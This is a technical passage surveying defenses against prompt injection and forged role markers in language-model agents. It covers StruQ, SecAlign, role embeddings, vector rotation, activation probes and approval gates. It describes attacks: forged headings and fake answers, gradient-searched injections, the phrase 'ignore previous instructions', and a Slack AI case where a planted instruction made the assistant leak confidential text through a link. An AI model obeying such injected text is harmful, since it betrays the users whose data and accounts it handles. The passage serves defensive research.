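The incidents in web servers, account systems and databases supported six rules. All six have some use in a model pipeline, but most protect only the steps before the model.

1. *Decode once* transfers fully. It rules out tokenizing a stored prompt again as one string, and it also covers the steps before tokenization. A web page that displays a control string normally stores its angle brackets as HTML codes, which the agent's browsing tool decodes. If Handlebars then escapes the text and a later component decodes HTML again, the control string comes back.

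2. *Reject malformed input* transfers to bytes but not to language. A server can refuse invalid UTF-8 as strictly as PostgreSQL does. A control string, though, is perfectly well-formed text that someone may have a good reason to write. Ordinary language has no grammar by which a program could call a message malformed, so there is no equivalent of rejecting an overlong slash.

3. *Canonicalize before checking* is essential for any application that filters control strings, as MITRE's advice on file paths would suggest. Nameless tokenization doesn't need it, because there is no check for a later step to undo. Against lookalike markers the rule can't work, since it requires a list of spellings that mean the same thing. Nobody can list every text that a model might take for a boundary. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases for the same reason, as there are endless ways to reword them.

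4. *Use a canonicalizer that is stable when repeated* applies to filters that delete text. Removing "END" from "ENENDD" leaves "END", so a single pass can create the very string it was supposed to remove. Chen and colleagues' filter repeats its deletions until the text stops changing. The content encoder deletes nothing and has no such problem.

5. *Let the check and the consumer share one parser* transfers halfway. Instead of searching for strings, a server can run each message through the tokenizer it actually uses and look for reserved identifiers in the result, which avoids the mismatch in Handlebars. But the final consumer is the model, and its way of recognizing boundaries is spread across its learned parameters, where no separate check can reproduce it. The mismatch can also affect the software that reads the model's output. Carlini, in *little bobby endoftext*, describes a chatbot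 that misbehaved when a message contained the end-of-document marker. Carlini's guess was that the chatbot's code ended a reply only at the end-of-conversation marker, while the model had learned to recognize both.

6. *Carry structure outside the data* transfers as far as the tokenizer, where it gives the strongest guarantee of the six. Nameless tokenization is this rule put into practice, and so is the way Mistral's library inserts its control tokens. The separation ends when the model receives its input, because the control tokens and the message tokens then form one sequence. Keeping them apart beyond that point requires changing the model.

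A model still needs other defenses behind a perfect tokenizer, unlike a database, where parameterized queries are enough to protect against the values they carry. *MetaBreak* (2025) and Zhan and colleagues both found that attackers who adapt can recover much of their lost success with ordinary tokens. A developer should therefore rely on the content encoder to keep control-token identifiers out of untrusted text, but not to hold attacks to any particular success rate.

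For the attacks that remain, David C recommends using ordinary code outside the model to limit what the model can do. One simple policy gives a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. An agent that opens an email from a stranger would then lose access to the user's files and payments until it had finished with the email, and a forged boundary in the email could not restore that access.

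## Separating roles inside the model and detecting confusion

Even a sound tokenizer leaves the model to deal with lookalike markers and text in another speaker's style.

### Warnings in the prompt

The cheapest defense is to add a warning to the prompt. Chen and colleagues tried four additions on Llama-7B, against an attack that puts a fake answer and a forged heading before the attacker's instruction:

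| Addition to the prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Quotation marks around the data | 85% |
| A warning before the data to ignore any instructions in it | 83% |
| A worked example in which the model ignores an injection | 48% |
| A reminder of the real task after the data | 39% |

Chang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in agents built on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Grok-3. As defenses, they tried a warning, delimiters around the data, and repeating the user's request. Forged templates still succeeded more often against these defenses than plain-text attacks did with no defense.

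They also tested two detectors, separate programs that scan tool results for injections. Both lowered the attack success rate, but they removed the whole tool result whenever they flagged anything in it, which often left the agent without the data it needed. The detectors also seemed to react mainly to role markers, since a fake conversation in plain text got past them more often than the same conversation with markers.

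### Training on structured queries

StruQ, a system built by Chen and colleagues, gives a model instructions and data as separate inputs. A formatting program marks the instruction and the data with reserved tokens and deletes any text in the data that spells one of those tokens. The model learns from examples to follow only the instruction.

About half of the training examples are ordinary. In a quarter, the data ends with a second instruction taken from another example. In the remaining quarter, the data also includes a fake answer and made-up delimiters before the second instruction. The correct output always answers only the original instruction.

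| Attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Forged headings, exact spelling | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Forged headings, best altered spelling | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Wording refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text found by a search using the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

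The filter deletes exact copies of the delimiters, so the row for altered headings is the better test of the training. Eight of the nine altered versions got past the filter, and none succeeded more than 1% of the time. Misspellings of StruQ's own reserved tokens never worked. But Chen and colleagues say that attacks using the real delimiters would work without the filter, so this training doesn't replace a sound tokenizer.

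The best of six handwritten attacks succeeded 16% of the time when the training examples included only plain injected instructions, 3% when they included only made-up delimiters, and 0% when they included both. This fits Edelman and colleagues' finding that resistance to one cue doesn't carry over to another, and suggests that developers should train on both. Teaching the model to reject prompts with the wrong delimiters raised the best attack's success rate to 70%, compared with 41% for an undefended model. The model also rejected some legitimate prompts.

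StruQ had little effect on the quality of answers. Llama's win rate against a reference model was 67.2% without StruQ and 67.6% with it, while Mistral's was 80.0% without it and 78.7% with it.

It is weakest against the automated attacks in the last two rows. The gradient search needs access to the model's parameters and about 256,000 queries for each case. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting how often one person can query a model, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run the search privately.

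A follow-up from an overlapping team attributes this weakness to the training objective. StruQ rewards the right answer, but a language model has an enormous number of possible answers, and making one more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore showed the model both answers and trained it to prefer the right one. For a prompt *x* that contains an injection, let *y*<sub>w</sub> be the answer to the real instruction and *y*<sub>l</sub> the answer to the injected one. The training minimizes

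−log σ(β log(π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)))

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the right answer gains probability relative to the starting model, or when the wrong answer loses it.

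On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest automated attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Handwritten attacks, including ones with fake delimiters, never succeeded against SecAlign. SecAlign's training changed less than 0.5% of the parameters and didn't reduce the quality of answers.

In most of these tests, the goal was to get the model to output a single harmless word in a one-turn exchange, which is far simpler than hijacking an agent. Attackers have also had time to adapt since then, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks that exploit a model's architecture to break defenses of this type.

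The instruction hierarchy extends the idea from two levels of authority to several. In the SecAlign paper's test of GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the hierarchy, an "ignore previous instructions" attack in a tool result succeeded 1% of the time. But that attack doesn't imitate another role, and a model trained to rank roles can still misidentify them. In tests by Chang and colleagues, forged role markers sharply raised the success rate of attacks on gpt-oss-120b, even though it had learned a five-level hierarchy.

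### A role signal on every token

A role marker appears only at the edge of a message, so in a long document thousands of tokens may separate it from the attacker's text. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the marker's influence probably fades over such distances, and proposes labelling every token with its role.

A model normally turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a table. Wu and colleagues add a second vector for the token's role:

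input vector = *E*<sub>token</sub>[*x*] + *E*<sub>role</sub>[*h*]

The number *x* identifies the token, and *h* is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The server sets *h*, so nothing an attacker types can change it. A forged marker in a web page gets the same "data" vector as the words around it. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the second table adds only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 parameters.

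With ordinary training data, role vectors raised the average share of attacks that Llama-2-13B resisted from 50.6% to 66.4%. The largest gain was against a fake answer followed by a new instruction, where resistance rose from 7.2% to 40.4%. Against the other three attacks, it rose by 7 to 13 points. When the training data also contained attacks, the model resisted nearly every familiar attack with or without role vectors, and role vectors raised resistance to unfamiliar attacks from 82.9% to 90.3%. Answer quality changed by no more than 1.5 points.

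Edelman and colleagues list this method among several that nobody had tested on forged special tokens. If that claim includes lookalikes, it is slightly too strong, because the fake-answer attack comes from StruQ's tests, where it copies the prompt's delimiters. However, Wu and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations and models of 8 and 13 billion parameters, and they report little protection against attackers who adapt.

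Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead of an added vector. Instructions keep their usual vectors. For data, the model groups the numbers in each token's vector into pairs and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The new pair has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, since *a* × (−*b*) + *b* × *a* = 0. The word "delete" in an email therefore reaches the model as a different vector from "delete" in a user's request. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model must be fine-tuned to interpret it.

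To measure the effect, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data part. Rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. It also lowered average attack success on four sets of injection tests, for example from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The training contained no attacks, so the improvement came from the change in architecture.

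In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues' added vectors gave almost no average benefit, which conflicts with the original results. The two groups tested some of the same models, including Llama 2 13B, but trained them on different data. Neither study shows what caused the disagreement.

Both methods require the server to identify which text is trustworthy. This is easy in an email program, where every email is data, but harder in a general chatbot, where a user may paste a stranger's document into a message. Chen and colleagues doubt that ordinary users would be willing to mark which parts of their messages are instructions. ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data, so a full set of roles would need more rotations.

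### The released models compared

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on forged role markers, using three released models that differ only in how they separate roles. The table gives the results with a standard tokenizer, which converts typed markers into control tokens:

| Test | No separation | Added role vectors | Rotated data vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
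| Attack: instruction alone | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack: misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack: forged user turn | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack: forged system turn | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

Rotating the vectors of data tokens stopped almost every attack. It probably works against forged control tokens because they keep their reserved identifiers but their vectors are rotated with the rest of the data, so the model never receives the vector it learned to treat as a boundary.

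Rotation also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points, although Zverev and colleagues had reported almost no loss. Zverev and colleagues had another model judge the general quality of answers, whereas Yang and colleagues used tasks with one correct short answer that depended on the user's text. If rotation makes text harder for a model to read closely, scores might fall more on the second kind of test.

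Role separation trained with rotation outperforms nameless tokenization, the tokenizer defense from Yang and colleagues, and leaves it nothing to add. They conclude the same about trained separation in general, but this does not hold for added role vectors, which lowered accuracy by only one point but let a forged user turn succeed 26.0% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization reduced this to 2.0% but raised the success rate of a forged system turn from 20.6% to 63.2%. A developer who combines the two defenses therefore has to test them together.

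### Gaps and separate streams

The server also gives the model a position number for each token. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, the 2025 paper on models' shortcuts for identifying roles, proposed leaving gaps in these numbers between messages. If one message ends at position 40, the next might begin at 540 instead of 41. A forged boundary inside a tool result would have no gap, because the server numbers that text consecutively.

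The change needs no new parameters, but the model has to learn what a gap means. Like a role marker, a gap is a signal only at the edge of a message, so it may fade over a long document in the way Wu and colleagues describe.

*Multi-stream LLMs* (Su et al., 2026) gives each role its own stream instead of joining all the messages into one sequence, so each token's role is explicit during training. This is the closest equivalent to a parameterized query, since the attacker's text never shares a sequence with the user's. It is a much larger change than adding a new vector or a gap, because today's chat templates and serving software are built for a single sequence.

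According to Edelman and colleagues, both papers report better resistance to prompt injection, but neither tested forged special tokens. A model could still learn to judge the speaker by style and mostly ignore the gap or the stream, as models already do with genuine markers. A test of this would need to place text that imitates a user's style and format in the tool's part of the input.

### Role probes as detectors

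The server that builds a prompt knows the true role of every token. If a probe of the model's activations classifies part of a tool result as user text, the server can detect the mismatch before the agent acts. Ye and colleagues, who built the first role probes to study role confusion, suggested using them as detectors but did not test this.

Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of an earlier message to the model and asking whether the user had sent it. In 1,000 conversations with forged messages and 1,000 without, this method detected every forgery and raised no false alarms on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. But when the attacker added a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. The extra questions also take a lot of computation.

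A probe avoids both problems, because it uses activations the model has already computed and doesn't rely on the model's answer. Edelman and colleagues' probe is a linear classifier that takes the activations from every layer and estimates whether each token belongs to a tool result. It detected all the forgeries on both models, with or without the added sentence.

Edelman and colleagues trained the probe on conversations whose messages had genuine role markers but contained only tokens drawn uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary. The messages varied in order and length. As in Ye and colleagues' training data, only the markers could reveal a message's role. Ye and colleagues had used single messages, however, and Edelman and colleagues credit the switch to whole conversations with making the probe reliable enough to use as a detector.

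Each tool result gets the score of its most suspicious token, because an average would let an attacker hide a forged message in a long, harmless page.

The main comparison covered only false positive rates between 0% and 1%. An agent may read hundreds of tool results a day, so even a 1% rate would interrupt its user several times a day. The clean examples were 2,156 agent runs and conversations. As attacks, Edelman and colleagues kept only forgeries that had worked on the model at least once in eight attempts, which left about 3,900 for Gemma and 6,700 for Qwen.

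On both models, the probe could detect more than 99% of these forgeries without a false alarm. It did better than the best of more than 100 probes built using Ye and colleagues' method, and better than classifiers trained directly on examples of injections. Classifiers trained only on imitations of a user's style, without forged markers, did worst.

Zero false alarms in 2,156 clean examples is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 700. Real tool results may also be harder than the test set, because a support ticket or email thread can contain a genuine conversation, and a probe that responds to user-like text might flag it. The forgeries came from a fixed set, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform against text optimized by an attacker to keep the probe's score low.

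The probe detects only role confusion. If a model correctly recognizes an instruction as part of a web page and obeys it anyway, the probe raises no alarm because the perceived role matches the actual one. Other researchers have trained probes to detect when an agent drifts from its task, which could catch some of these cases.

Companies have begun to use probes in deployed models. According to Edelman and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes linear probes that flag injected instructions. The researchers found that their own forged requests influenced the model about as much as a real user's, but they don't say whether Anthropic's probes were active during the tests. Only the company that runs a closed model can build such a detector, because outsiders can't read the model's activations.

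### Limits on what the agent can do

If a model misidentifies a speaker and no detector catches the error, the harm depends on what the agent can do next. Zverev and colleagues cite two 2025 proposals for managing the flow of instructions and data with controls outside the model. These controls work even if the model has misidentified the speaker.

The server can record whether the agent has read outside text since the user's last message. If the agent has, ordinary code can hold back certain tool calls until the user approves them. The calls to hold back are those that send money or information to someone else, as several of the most dangerous tasks in Edelman and colleagues' test suite do. These tasks include paying an invoice to an outside account, redirecting future payments, emailing a bank statement and forwarding a document.

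Banning every action after an agent reads outside text would make many agents useless, since even adding a meeting from an email to the calendar means acting on a stranger's words. An agent could be allowed to add meetings without approval but still need permission to share the calendar. A forged message could then add a false meeting.

The user's approval has to reach the server directly, for example through a button in the application. If the agent determines whether the user has agreed, an attacker can forge the agreement along with the request.

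Even when an agent's tools are restricted, its answers can leak information. The SecAlign paper describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this on Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's messages. An attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When another user asked about confidential information, the assistant also retrieved the attacker's message and followed the instruction, producing a link with the confidential text encoded in the address. Clicking the link sent the text to the attacker. An application that handles private data therefore also has to control which links and images an answer can contain.

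Requiring approval for risky tool calls could make detectors more practical. The detectors in Chang and colleagues' tests stalled the agent because they deleted whole tool results. A server could instead leave the text in place when a probe raises an alarm and ask the user to approve any risky call. If the alarm was false, the user could approve the call with a click and the agent could continue the task.
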